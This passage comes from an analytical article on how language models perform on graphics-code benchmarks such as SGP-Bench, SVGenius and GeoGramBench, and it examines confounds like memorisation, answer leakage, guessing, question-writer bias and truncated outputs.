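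The method is less reliable on other models. The score of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters rose from 43.2% to 51.4% with 25,000 examples, but with 55,000 it fell to 41.0%, below where it started. Gemma 1.1 with 7 billion parameters improved from 39.3% to 47.3%.

### Did the captions improve other abilities?

Qiu and colleagues also report that this training improves general reasoning. They trained the base version of the same Llama model on Open-Instruct, a set of 143,000 ordinary questions and answers, then repeated the training with graphics examples mixed in. One version taught the model to describe code, and a reversed version taught it to write code from a description.

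| Benchmark | Open-Instruct only (%) | With descriptions (%) | With reversed examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGIEval, exam questions | 23.7 | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 24.9 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 48.2 | 50.7 | 51.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard, reasoning | 59.5 | 60.7 | 60.2 |
| MMLU, 57 subjects | 60.4 | 61.0 | 61.1 |
| SQuAD 2.0, reading | 28.9 | 28.7 | 31.6 |

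Adding descriptions raised 14 of the 15 published scores by 0.2 to 6.6 points. The largest gain was on AGIEval, and the only fall was 0.2 points on SQuAD. Most AGIEval questions have four or five options, so the starting score of 23.7% is about what guessing would give. The gain there may mainly reflect the model learning to answer in a usable form.

One weakness of the comparison is that Qiu and colleagues tried five amounts of graphics data, from 10,000 to 72,000 examples, and reported the best result. If they chose the best amount separately for each benchmark, data that had no effect would still have beaten the single baseline run by chance five times out of six, or on 12 or 13 of the 15 benchmarks. The small gains, such as 0.6 points on MMLU, could easily have arisen this way.

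The mixtures also contained 7% to 50% more examples than the baseline. Qiu and colleagues describe no control run with the same number of extra ordinary examples, so we cannot tell whether graphics code helped or any additional training would have done the same.

A later experiment shows how useful such a control can be. In *Multimodal Thinking with Renderable Programs*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve geometry problems by writing SVG code that adds lines to the given picture, such as a diagonal or a radius. Software renders the code and returns the new picture to the model. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal number of ordinary worked solutions.

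Qwen2.5-VL, a vision model with 7 billion parameters, scored 19.5% without further training, 21.8% after the ordinary training and 30.9% after the SVG training, so about a fifth of the total gain required no graphics code. In a separate set of runs, the model scored 20.2% without SVG, 23.8% when it wrote the code but never saw the drawing, and 26.8% when it also saw the drawing. Writing the code and seeing the drawing each contributed about half of the gain from SVG. These models drew as an aid to mathematics, so the result doesn't confirm Qiu and colleagues' claim about general reasoning, but it shows that graphics code can improve scores beyond what extra data does.

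### Learning to draw from feedback

The largest gain at a fixed size comes from drawing instead of reading. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models*, used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters to write SVG code from a caption. The model produces several programs for each caption, and the software renders them. A separate vision model measures how closely each picture matches the caption. In the simplest version,

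reward = validity × similarity

where validity is 1 if the answer has the right format and the code renders, and 0 otherwise, and similarity is the vision model's score on a scale from 0 to 1. The software then compares each program with the others for the same caption:

advantage = (reward - group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes programs with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The method needs no examples of correct SVG code. The training set had 95,026 captions, half for photographs from the COCO collection and half for vector illustrations.

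The researchers tested the trained model on SGP-GenBench, their own benchmark. One part has 3,200 prompts that ask for particular colours, shapes, positions or numbers of objects, and another AI model marks the drawings out of 100. Training raised the model's average from 8.8 to 60.8. GPT-4o scored 48.3, DeepSeek-R1 57.4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, 84.8. The score for colour improved most, from 7.1 to 84.3. The score for drawing the right total number of objects rose only from 42.6 to 63.4, far below GPT-4o's 85.9.

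The number of parameters stayed the same, so none of this gain came from size. But a starting score of 8.8 leaves a lot of room for easy improvement, and some of the gain probably came from learning to write usable SVG at all. Another part of the benchmark uses COCO captions, so the model's training had included very similar prompts.

The researchers tested whether the training enabled the model to produce drawings it couldn't before, or only made good drawings more frequent. They generated many samples from an early version of the model and kept the best. By extrapolation, they estimated that matching the later versions would take between a million and a hundred million attempts per caption. They cite earlier work on mathematics problems, where a hundred to a thousand attempts were enough.

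Chen, Zhang and colleagues trained one version of the model to explain its plan before writing the drawing code and another to write the code directly, and the two scored about the same. They suggest that the program itself serves as the plan, since it builds the picture one part at a time. Reading a finished program is a different task, and a model that answers with a single letter writes no program that could serve as its plan.

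### Does more training on code help?

One of the three programming models that Qiu and colleagues tested was worse at reading SVG and CAD files than the general model it was built from, though specialising in code might be expected to help. That model, CodeQwen1.5, is the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 with further training on 3 trillion tokens of code. It scored 30.1% on SVG and 37.6% on CAD, while the ordinary Qwen-1.5 of the same size scored 37.6% and 48.6%.

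The other two did reasonably well for their size. Codestral, with 22 billion parameters, scored 49.1% on SVG and 60.2% on CAD. This put it about level with the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 on SVG and 2.7 points above it on CAD. DeepSeek-Coder-V2, with 16 billion parameters, scored 45.1% on SVG, compared with 42.4% for the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2.

In *SVGenius*, the 3-billion-parameter coding version of Qwen2.5 also did poorly, scoring below the general version on all six groups of questions. Its scores on semantic questions average 22%, slightly below chance, so it may often have failed to give a usable answer. CodeQwen1.5's SVG score is also close to chance. These results show that training on trillions of tokens of code is not enough to ensure that a model reads drawings well, though they don't show that such training does harm.

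### Adjusting for practice on the task

A newer model may score higher because its developer trained it more on the kind of task in the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes this from cheating, because the developer need not have used any of the test's own questions. Adding many multiple-choice questions or mathematics problems to the training data is enough to raise scores on tests of that type.

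To give every model the same practice, the researchers fine-tuned over 50 open models on the same task-related data and then tested them again. Before the fine-tuning, models from after November 2023 scored higher on MMLU and GSM8K than older models with equal training compute, but this advantage largely disappeared afterwards. Abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly in large models also appeared in smaller ones and improved more smoothly.

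Qiu and colleagues trained two generations of Llama on the same captions, which allows a rough version of this adjustment for graphics code. Before this training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 led Llama 3 by 3.5 points. After 10,000 examples the two were level, at 48.0% and 48.2%, and after 25,000 Llama 3 was 1.1 points ahead. This suggests that a little training can teach most of what gave the newer model its advantage.

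However, the evidence is weak, because the two models had different training settings and Llama 3's later collapse reopened the gap. Training on the same number of examples also did not remove every difference. Llama 3 led Gemma 1.1 by 3.9 points before training and by 4.6 points after 25,000 examples.

Luo and colleagues tried something similar on a much smaller scale. They set aside 300 of GeoGramBench's 500 problems for training, added solutions from R1, and tested on the remaining 200. A model trained on 1,000 general reasoning examples scored 38.2%. Adding 100 geometry problems raised this to 41.2%, and adding all 300 raised it to 41.8%. They conclude that an inherent weakness in handling geometry limits the model more than a lack of data does. But with 200 test problems, the margin of error could be up to 9 or 10 points, and 300 examples are very few compared with the 800,000 used to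 train the distilled models.

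## Why do some graphics questions improve much less than others?

Average accuracy can rise even when some kinds of question improve much less than others. From the smallest Llama 3.1 model to the largest, accuracy on SGP-Bench rose by 20 points on counting and 15 on colour, but by less than 4 on naming the object in the picture. This is probably because the code states colours directly, while a model has to work out the object from many coordinates. When an answer depends on many steps, accuracy can stay near chance while each step improves, and then rise quickly. This explains some, but not all, of the results on graphics code.

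### Five kinds of question

Qiu and colleagues score each of their five types of SVG question separately. The naming questions, which they call "semantic", are the ones about the drawing as a whole. The table gives the accuracy of the three Llama 3.1 models in percent.

| Type | Questions | 8B | 70B | 405B | Gain, 8B to 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 819 | 38.5 | 54.3 | 58.4 | 19.9 |
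| Colour | 864 | 66.7 | 78.8 | 81.6 | 14.9 |
| Reasoning | 355 | 26.8 | 41.1 | 38.9 | 12.1 |
| Shape | 1,217 | 53.3 | 65.9 | 64.7 | 11.4 |
| Naming | 1,085 | 33.9 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 3.7 |

The naming gain is slightly smaller than its 4.0-point margin of error, so these scores don't show that the largest model names objects better than the smallest. The 70-billion-parameter model does seem better than the smallest, by 6.1 points.

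Part of the contrast comes from measuring improvement in percentages. In log-odds, after correction for chance, naming improved by 0.4, colour by 0.9 and counting by 1.3. The gap between naming and counting is still clear, but the gap between naming and colour is only about as large as its margin of error.

The contrast with colour is more convincing because it appears across model families. In all eight families that Qiu and colleagues tested at more than one size, the gain from the smallest model to the largest was bigger on colour than on naming. The median gain was about 15 points on colour and 3 on naming. InternLM2 and Yi-1.5 did not improve at naming.

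Stronger models get better at naming. Between Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, accuracy rose by 13.0 points on naming and 8.8 on colour. *InternVL3.5* reports newer results in which the largest open model in that family scored about the same as GPT-5 on colour (92.1% against 91.7%) but lower on naming (51.2% against 67.8%). Naming accounts for about three-fifths of GPT-5's overall lead. Accuracy on colour is close to its ceiling for these models, so further gains have to come from the other question types.

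### Reading a colour and recognising an object

As with the fish drawing, a model may get a colour right by matching words in the file, but it has to work out the object from the positions of its parts. If the file contains several colours, the model can still beat guessing by ruling out options that don't appear there. The 2-billion-parameter model in *InternVL3.5* scored 45.4% on colour but only 25.2% on naming the object, which is chance level. Matching colours without recognising the object would produce this kind of gap.

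Some of the difficulty with precise positions seems to remain even when a model can see the picture and doesn't have to work out the geometry from code. In *SVGEval*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a drawing's code, the rendered picture and the text prompt behind it, and asked them to rate the drawing's quality. The models were fairly good at judging whether the drawing matched the prompt, but worse at judging its geometry and layout. Judging the match was easier than naming an unknown object, because the prompt told the models what the drawing was supposed to show.

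Colour questions aren't always easier than questions about meaning. On the 2026 test by Deganutti and colleagues, GPT-5.4 did better on meaning than on visible properties. The visible properties included aspect ratio and dominant colour, which can require comparing areas. Some of the meaning questions asked for the design category or likely use, which a model may be able to guess after recognising only part of the drawing. The work an answer requires seems to matter more than the topic of the question.

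### A likely error in the GPT scores

Qiu and colleagues write that ChatGPT does well on naming, its second-best category after colour. That claim rests on the naming scores of GPT-4o (78.7%) and GPT-4 Turbo (76.4%), which do not fit the models' published averages, as shown in the comparison of generations.

The average should equal the total number of correct answers divided by 4,340. Multiplying each score by the number of questions of that type gives the implied number of correct answers, rounded here to a whole number.

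| Type | Questions | GPT-4o score (%) | Correct answers | Llama 3.1 405B score (%) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming | 1,085 | 78.7 | 854 | 37.6 | 408 |
| Counting | 819 | 55.3 | 453 | 58.4 | 478 |
| Colour | 864 | 83.2 | 719 | 81.6 | 705 |
| Shape | 1,217 | 69.6 | 847 | 64.7 | 787 |
| Reasoning | 355 | 47.1 | 167 | 38.9 | 138 |
| All | 4,340 | | 3,040 | | 2,516 |

For Llama, 2,516 / 4,340 is 58.0%, which matches the published average. For GPT-4o, 3,040 / 4,340 is 70.0%, but the published average is 63.3%. If the average and the other four scores are right, GPT-4o's naming score must be

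(0.633 × 4,340 - 2,186) / 1,085 = 51.7%

where 2,186 is the number of correct answers on the other four types. For GPT-4 Turbo, the same calculation gives a naming score of 46.1%. For each of the other 32 models in the table, the calculated and published averages agree to within 0.8 points.

The most likely explanation is a mistake in the two naming scores rather than in the averages, though only the models' individual answers could confirm it. When Qiu and colleagues asked the same questions after shifting each drawing slightly, GPT-4o scored 62.5%, close to its listed average of 63.3%, and no other model lost more than 2 points. GPT-5's naming score of 67.8% is also lower than the 78.7% listed for GPT-4o, although GPT-5 did better on every other type.

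If GPT-4o's naming score were about 52%, it would do worse on naming than on colour, shape or counting, as most models do. The claim about ChatGPT is also false for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, whose scores do add up. Both do worse on naming than on any of the other four question types.

### Handwritten digits drawn as outlines

Qiu and colleagues made a harder naming test, SGP-MNIST, from a collection of handwritten digits. It has 1,000 SVG programs, 100 for each digit, and the model has to say which digit each one draws. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time.

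| Model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.0 |
| Qwen-2, 72B | 11.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.2 |
| Llama 3, 70B | 10.0 |
| Qwen-1.5, 110B | 10.0 |

With 1,000 questions, the margin of error around chance is about 1.9 points. GPT-4o therefore did slightly better than guessing, and none of the others clearly did. A model that gave the same digit every time would score exactly 10.0%.

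The code for these digits traces the outline of each pen stroke, so a 1 is a long thin loop instead of a line, and a 0 is a rounder one. There are no colours or separate parts to serve as clues. The model has to work out the width and curvature of a wobbly loop from its coordinates, while a person can recognise the drawn digit at a glance.

GPT-4o's 13% on SGP-MNIST dates from 2024, and there seem to be no published scores for later models, so it is weak evidence of how current systems would perform. GPT-6 Astra's jump on *PixelBench*, which also requires assembling a picture from text, is a reason to expect newer models to do better.

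*MNIST-PRO* (2026) tests newer models on handwritten digits, but the models see partial views of an image instead of reading code. With images alone, GPT-5.6 Sol at a very high reasoning setting recognised 76.7% of the digits made of simple strokes (1, 4 and 7), 52.5% of those with closed loops (0, 6, 8 and 9) and 40.0% of the strongly curved ones (2, 3 and 5). These percentages appear to come from only 30 or 40 digits per group, but the gap between simple and curved digits exceeds its margin of error. So a capable 2026 model can still have difficulty recognising a curved digit from partial views.

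### How errors add up over many steps

The arithmetic of the ten-token answer, which is right only if every token is, also shows why such a task might improve late. If an answer requires k steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, then

accuracy = p^k

On a multiple-choice test with m options, a model that makes a mistake may still guess correctly. If it then guesses at random, the formula becomes

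accuracy = p^k + (1 - p^k) / m

The table compares a task of 3 steps with one of 30.

| Probability per step | 3 steps (%) | 30 steps (%) | 30 steps, four options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 51.2 | 0.1 | 25.1 |
| 0.90 | 72.9 | 4.2 | 28.2 |
| 0.95 | 85.7 | 21.5 | 41.1 |
| 0.99 | 97.0 | 74.0 | 80.5 |

Accuracy on the short task rises at every stage, but accuracy on the long task barely rises at first, even though the model makes half as many mistakes per step at p = 0.90 as at 0.80. Raising p from 0.80 to 0.81 adds less than a tenth of a point on the 30-step task without options, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 19 points. A model that improves steadily on each step can therefore appear to fail at the long task for a long time and then suddenly succeed.

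With ten options, 30 steps that each succeed with probability 0.90 give an accuracy of 13.8%, close to GPT-4o's score on the digits. Five steps at 0.50 give 12.8%, which fits about as well, so we can't infer both the number of steps and their reliability from one score.

The formula makes several assumptions that often fail:

- Every step is necessary. In practice a drawing may contain spare clues, so a model can recognise a fish even if it misplaces the eye.
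- Mistakes are independent. If the model has one wrong idea of the whole figure, many steps go wrong together, and accuracy is higher than p^k because the mistakes are concentrated in fewer answers.
- The model never corrects a mistake. If it caught half of its errors, a p of 0.90 would become 0.95, and accuracy on the 30-step task would rise from 4% to 21%.
- Every question has the same number of steps. Suppose half the questions need 3 steps and half need 57, so that the average is still 30. At 0.90 the accuracy is then 37% instead of 4%, and at 0.99 it is 77% instead of 74%. The flat stretch has gone.

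The average score on a benchmark with a wide mix of easy and hard questions will tend to improve smoothly, even if each question goes quickly from failure to success.

### Colour and naming with the same formula

Llama 3.1's scores allow a rough test of whether naming is harder than colour only because it takes more steps, each equally reliable. If so, the smallest model's chance-corrected scores imply that naming takes 3.6 times as many steps. Given its 81.6% on colour, the largest model should then score about 52% on naming, but it scored 37.6%.

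So naming differs from the colour task in more than length. The larger model seems to have improved more at finding and matching colours than at working out positions and recognising arrangements, and using a single p for all steps does not account for that difference.

### Simple and complicated drawings with the same formula

*SVGenius* sorts its drawings into easy, medium and hard. Across the 16 models in the full results, average accuracy on questions about visible attributes falls from 61% on easy drawings to 37% on medium ones and 30% on hard ones.

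Easy drawings average 2.1 paths, medium ones 9.9 and hard ones 16.0. If the number of steps grew in proportion to the average number of paths, a medium drawing would need 4.6 times as many steps as an easy one, and a hard drawing 7.5 times as many. Under that assumption, each model's score on easy drawings predicts its scores on medium and hard ones. The table gives the predicted and actual accuracies on visible attributes, in percent.

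| Model | Easy | Medium, predicted | Medium, actual | Hard, predicted | Hard, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.7 | 47.4 | 35.5 | 35.6 | 42.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.3 | 43.3 | 47.4 | 32.6 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 77.8 | 39.8 | 40.8 | 30.4 | 31.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.2 | 35.7 | 55.1 | 28.2 | 44.4 |

The predictions are close for Claude and Gemini, and GPT-4o's results differ from its predictions by no more than the margin of error. But there are so few medium and hard questions that quite different formulas would also fit. DeepSeek-R1 did much better than predicted at both levels. It reasons at length before answering, which may let it correct some of its mistakes, or it may be better at finding the few paths that a question is about.

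For questions about meaning, the formula fails badly. It predicts that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would score 40% on medium drawings and 30% on hard ones, but the model scored 65.8% and 71.1%, compared with 77.8% on easy ones. GPT-4o's scores also dropped from easy to medium drawings and partly recovered on hard ones, at 67.9%, 56.6% and 64.4%. A complicated drawing gives the model more to read but may also contain more clues to what the drawing shows, and the model can answer a question about likely use without reading every path.

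### What goes wrong on geometry problems

GeoGramBench allows a similar test without a correction for chance. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1 scored 60.3% at the easiest level and 11.0% at the hardest. Under the formula, the hardest problems would need about 4.4 times as many steps as the easiest, because 0.603^4.4 is roughly 0.11. Applying the same ratio to the larger distilled models' scores on the easiest problems predicts 25% at the hardest level for the 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 24.2%, and 37% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 35.9%. With only about a hundred problems per level, some of this agreement is probably luck.

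GPT-5 does not fit this pattern, because its 90.4% at the easiest level predicts about 64% at the hardest, and its published score there is 39.3%. The shortfall of about 25 points slightly exceeds a cautious 23-point margin of error, though it would fall just inside that margin if we used the recalculated average of 42.1%. A mix of short and long problems could explain the shortfall. At the hardest level, GPT-5 scored 80.7% on lengths but only 21.8% on volumes, so the problems it still fails may have many more steps, or different kinds of steps.

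Luo and colleagues also read many wrong answers to see where the models' reasoning failed. They describe patterns from examples but do not count how often each occurs. Models mixed up clockwise and anticlockwise, had trouble with horizontal and vertical directions, and attached the label of a point or angle to the wrong part of the figure. In one problem, QwQ misread the direction of an arc and then began to treat the angle it had already worked out as uncertain. These cases fit the idea that a small local mistake can spoil a long solution.

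Other failures in the same analysis came from the choice of method. The models tended to calculate with coordinates even where a geometric argument would have been much shorter, and they rarely added a helpful line or point to the figure. The number of steps thus depends partly on the model, and each extra step is another chance to make a mistake. A newer model could improve sharply by finding a shorter solution, even if it were no more reliable at each step.

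## Could the gains come from the test itself?

Some of the gains could come from the test itself, but researchers have checked some possible causes much better than others. On SGP-Bench, larger models keep most of their advantage when every coordinate in the drawings changes, so recall of exact files is unlikely to explain that advantage. But no published study seems to have measured how often models can answer questions about graphics code without seeing the code. Test flaws can also hide gains. In one test, a limit on output length made several newer models look far worse than they are.

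### Memorised files

The SVG icons in SGP-Bench come from a public collection, so a model may have seen them during training. Larger models can memorise more, which could raise their scores even if they don't understand drawings any better.

To test for this, Qiu and colleagues made ten altered copies of each drawing, five moved by a small random distance and five both moved and rotated. They rewrote the coordinates in the code instead of adding one command that moves the whole picture. If they moved the fish from the first section 3 units right and 2 down, the centre of its body would change from (90, 60) to (93, 62), and every other point would shift by the same amount. The picture would still show a fish, and the answers to the questions would stay the same.

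Average accuracy across the 34 models rose by 0.7 points when the drawings were moved and fell by 1.5 points when they were also rotated. GPT-4o had one of the two largest falls with rotation, from 63.3% to 58.6%. A model that relied on the exact numbers should have done worse even on the drawings that were only moved. Rotation also makes the code harder to read, because horizontal and vertical lines become slanted.

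The same data show whether the gains from size and generation survive. The table gives some of these gains in percentage points.

| Comparison | Original | Moved | Moved and rotated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B to 70B | 11.9 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B to 405B | 11.5 | 10.6 | 10.0 |
| Qwen-1.5, 7B to 110B | 12.3 | 11.5 | 8.8 |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, 70B | 2.6 | 2.5 | 2.9 |
| Qwen-1.5 to Qwen-2, 72B | 7.1 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
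| Claude 3 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.9 | 8.8 | 8.3 |

In all eight families, the largest model still beat the smallest on the moved and rotated drawings, and the median gain fell only from about 10 points to about 9. The gains between generations shrank more, from an average of 5.6 points to 4.1 across the five pairs, and Qwen's gain fell by more than half. Qwen-2 may have memorized some of the original files, or it may just be worse at reading rotated shapes.

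The test could miss some memorisation. Before moving a path, the researchers converted its relative coordinates to absolute ones, so a reader no longer has to keep a running total. This could make the code easier to read and hide a small drop in performance for a model that had relied on memorisation. A copy with absolute coordinates but no movement would have separated the two effects. The colours and the order of the shapes also stayed the same, so a model might still recognise a familiar file.

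Altering the drawings also can't show whether a model has memorised the questions, which have been public since 2024. There seem to be no results on altered drawings for later models such as GPT-5.

### Why a high consistency score proves little

Qiu and colleagues also report a consistency score. For each question, they calculate the share of the five altered copies that received the model's most common answer, whether or not it was right. If a model answers A, A, A, B and A, its consistency on that question is 0.8. The final score is the average over all questions.

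Most models scored above 0.8 on this consistency measure, which the researchers take as evidence of real comprehension. But a model that always picks option A would have a perfect consistency of 1.0 and an accuracy of 25%. A model that guesses at random would have a consistency of about 0.5, because some of its five guesses would agree by chance.

In these results, the consistency score had little to do with understanding. Gemma 1.1 with 2 billion parameters had a consistency of 0.95 on the moved drawings but an accuracy of 32% on the originals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a consistency of 0.90. Three of the four most consistent models had accuracies below 36%.

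A better measure would be the share of questions a model answers correctly on all five copies. *Humanity's First Exam* uses this kind of score, which gives no credit for repeating a wrong answer.

### Answers left in the code

The code for a drawing can contain the answer to a question about the drawing. Luo and colleagues found many such cases while building GeoGramBench, and they distinguish two kinds.

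In direct leakage, the answer appears in the code. For example, a problem might ask for the radius of the circle around a 6-by-8 rectangle. The answer is 5, and a model can copy it if the code contains "circle((0,0),5)". Rescaling the drawing prevents this. At half size, the code would show a 3-by-4 rectangle and a radius of 2.5, while the text would still give the sides as 6 and 8.

Indirect leakage occurs when the code doesn't state the answer but makes it trivial to calculate. If a problem asks for the area of a square and the code puts its corners 7 units apart, the model only has to multiply 7 by 7. Luo and colleagues changed or hid such numbers. Here, they could draw the square with sides of 4, so the model would have to work out the real length from the text.

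These repairs can cause new problems. One published example asks for the ratio of two parts of a triangle's side, and the answer is 3. The original coordinates revealed this ratio, so the researchers moved a corner, which changed the ratio in the drawing to 4. A model will now get the question wrong if it measures the drawing, though it can still work out the answer from the text if it ignores the code.

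A second example has the opposite problem, because a model that relies on the text will be marked wrong. The question gives the area of a triangle inside a rectangle, states that the rectangle's sides have a ratio of 3 to 2, and asks for the longer side. The text implies a length of about 8.5, but the official answer is 8, which fits the 4-to-3 rectangle in the code.

The researchers also left 47 of the 500 problems unmodified because they considered these problems high-quality. Of the 47, 42 came from MATH-500, a test in which they had found many leaked answers. Even if all 47 leaked, they could account for at most 9.4 points of the 49.5-point gain from GPT-4o to o1, so most of the gain must have another cause.

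SVG files can leak answers too, for example through a title or an element named "tail". Qiu and colleagues do not describe any step to remove such names.

### Questions a model can guess

Some questions are easy to guess even if the code doesn't leak the answer. One CAD question in SGP-Bench asks about the shape of an object's central hole and offers square, hexagonal, circular and triangular as options. Most holes in machine parts are round, so the correct answer, "circular", is also a good guess.

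The way to check for this is to give the model the question and the options but withhold the program. Let g be the model's accuracy in that test, and let r be the share of questions it can answer by reading the program. If it guesses on the rest, then

accuracy = r + (1 - r)g

r = (accuracy - g) / (1 - g)

This is the usual correction for chance, except that it uses the model's own guessing rate instead of 25%. It assumes that questions about easily read drawings are no easier to guess than other questions.

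The correction matters for comparisons because a larger model knows more about the world and may guess better. The two Llama 3 models score 42.9% and 54.8% on SVG. With the usual guessing rate of 25%, r rises from 24% to 40%. If the smaller model could instead guess 30% of the answers correctly and the larger one 40%, r would rise only from 18% to 25%, and more than half of the improvement in reading would disappear.

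The real guessing rates are unknown, because there seem to be no published results for SGP-Bench, SVGenius, GeoGramBench or Graphic-Design-Bench in which models answer the questions without seeing the program. Running these tests would take little compute, since the prompts would contain no long drawing code.

In the "SVG Blind VQA" test in *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026), the models see the code but not the picture, so the test is not such a check despite its name. It also favors changed versions of the base model, because the researchers kept only the 1,370 of 3,000 questions that the base model had answered incorrectly. The base model scores zero on those answers, so any changed version will almost certainly look better. With four options per question, even random guessing would produce an apparent gain of 25 points.

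### Guessing on tests with pictures and videos

Tests that use pictures or videos suggest how large the problem could be. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that a model scored 6 to 28 points above chance on each of six video benchmarks without seeing the videos. Removing the question as well eliminated most of this advantage, so the model had apparently relied more on combining the question with general knowledge than on quirks in the answer options.

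However, guessing may not explain the difference between models. In *HumanVQA* (2026), models scored 49% to 60% without the picture and 57% to 94% with it. The best and worst models were 37 points apart with the picture but only 11 points apart without it, so most of the 37-point gap must come from using the picture. Researchers could make the same comparison for graphics code by running every model both ways.

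It is best to run the test without pictures when a model first comes out. *HumanVQA* lost access to one version of Gemini and had to use a newer one for this run.

Models can rarely solve some visual tests without the picture. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a model solved 53.6% of 522 visual tasks with the picture and 6.6% without it. Without the picture, it solved only four tasks on all three attempts, and many of its other correct answers were to questions with two possible answers.

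A test can still allow shortcuts even if a model scores low without the picture. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) describes two multiple-choice tests on which a small model scored close to 25% by guessing. After the model was trained on the text of the questions, without any pictures, its score rose by 5.4 points on one test and 13.6 on the other. The second test therefore contained more patterns that a model could learn, and a newer model might already know them from similar questions.

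Screening out questions that one model can guess may not stop a later model from guessing the rest, as the title of *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) suggests. The paper describes a screening method for legal questions. The researchers show a model only a question's four options, in eight random orders, and reject the question if the model picks the right option at least five times. Random guessing would do that on 2.7% of questions. Before screening, the model picked the right option all eight times on 1,419 questions, when chance would predict fewer than one.

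### Who wrote the questions?

GPT-4o wrote the questions for the main part of SGP-Bench and was also one of the models tested. This could raise its score, and perhaps the scores of other OpenAI models. The questions may reflect assumptions these models share about what a typical drawing contains, which would make the answers easier for them to guess. The models may also repeat mistakes GPT-4o made when writing the questions, and so get credit for matching official answers that are wrong.

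In the human check, people's most common answer differed from the official one on 10% of the questions, so a model could gain at most about 10 points by agreeing with wrong official answers, and probably far less. Any advantage GPT-4o had was too small to put it first, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat it by 4.1 points on SVG and 0.9 on CAD.

The gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o is the most exposed to this bias, because GPT-4o graded work like its own. The comparisons within Llama or Qwen are safer, since neither family helped write the questions. In *SVGenius*, however, a Qwen model wrote the questions, so Qwen's scores there deserve the same caution.

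Deganutti and colleagues avoided this problem because Claude wrote their SVG questions and they reported results only for models from OpenAI and Google. Qiu and colleagues didn't need a question writer for their handwritten digits because the original collection includes a label for each digit.

Researchers could measure the bias directly by having models from OpenAI and another developer each write questions about the same drawings. If GPT-4o's lead over GPT-3.5 Turbo were smaller on the other developer's questions, the difference would show how much GPT-4o had gained from questions written by an OpenAI model.

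### Unfinished answers scored as failures

The output limit in Vector-Bench, the SVG editing test by Gupta and Hebbar, cut off most of GPT-5's answers and all of Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's. The results table lists the share of cut-off answers separately from the error rate, which covers problems such as a failed connection to the provider and is 0% for both models.

The token limit ranged from 4,096 to 7,002, depending on the drawing, and the model had to return the whole corrected file. In one fully successful run, Claude Sonnet 5 used 3,521 of the 4,243 tokens allowed, which left little room for lengthy reasoning.

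Gupta and Hebbar score each requested repair by how far it moved the drawing towards its correct state, and give no credit for an unusable file. Dividing a model's average score by its share of usable files gives its average progress on those files alone.

| Model | Outputs cut off (%) | Progress, all tasks (%) | Progress, valid files only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 54.0 | 54 |
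| GPT-5 | 85 | 9.1 | 61 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 | 54.5 | 55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 100 | 0.0 | no valid files |
| Qwen3 Coder | 0 | 54.7 | 55 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 32.5 | 39.8 | 61 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 92.5 | 4.9 | 65 |

Qwen seems to get much worse over three releases when all tasks are counted, falling from 54.7% to 4.9%, but it seems to improve when only valid files are counted. Neither trend is reliable, because the three models differ in size and purpose and Qwen3.6 produced only three valid files out of 40. GPT-5 produced six, and the tasks that a model finishes are probably easier than the rest.

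The table also puts Google's lightest model more than 54 points ahead of its Pro model, although the Pro model never finished an answer. Gupta and Hebbar warn that their results are not a general ranking of intelligence. The proper remedy is to rerun the unfinished tasks with a higher output limit. *PixelBench* did this when it tested models on drawing, raising the limit for outputs that were cut off and giving a zero only to finished outputs in an invalid format.

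Software that misreads finished answers can distort scores as much. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* reports that in one run on a video benchmark, with the video withheld, a model scored 17.3% when the benchmark's own program read its answers and 50.8% when a different program read the same responses. SGP-Bench's strict answer format could similarly raise a newer model's score if that model follows the format more reliably.

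### Prompts and reasoning effort

Giving every model the same prompt doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Qiu and colleagues told models to think step by step before answering. That instruction can help an ordinary model, but a model with reasoning training does this anyway, so the results could slightly understate the newer model's advantage.

Reasoning effort can matter much more. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on easy mathematics and symbol prompts by 42 points. So a comparison between generations could reverse if one model ran at a low setting and the other at a high one.

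Researchers can give both models the same number of tokens, which shows how well each uses a fixed budget, or raise the budget until neither model improves, which shows the best each can do. Both methods are reasonable, but readers need to know which one the researchers chose.

*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined research that tested language models in fields such as medicine, law and coding. Among the papers whose full text it checked, only 21.2% of those on reasoning models stated whether reasoning was on or off, and only 18.4% of all papers gave the date of the tests.

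### Checks for a credible comparison

A gain should exceed its margin of error, and researchers should account for extra training on similar tasks. Six further checks would rule out most of the explanations above. No study of graphics code has met all of them.

- **Test altered copies of the drawings.** Qiu and colleagues did this, but only for models available in 2024.
- **Remove answers from the code.** Luo and colleagues did this for most of GeoGramBench, but left 47 problems unmodified.
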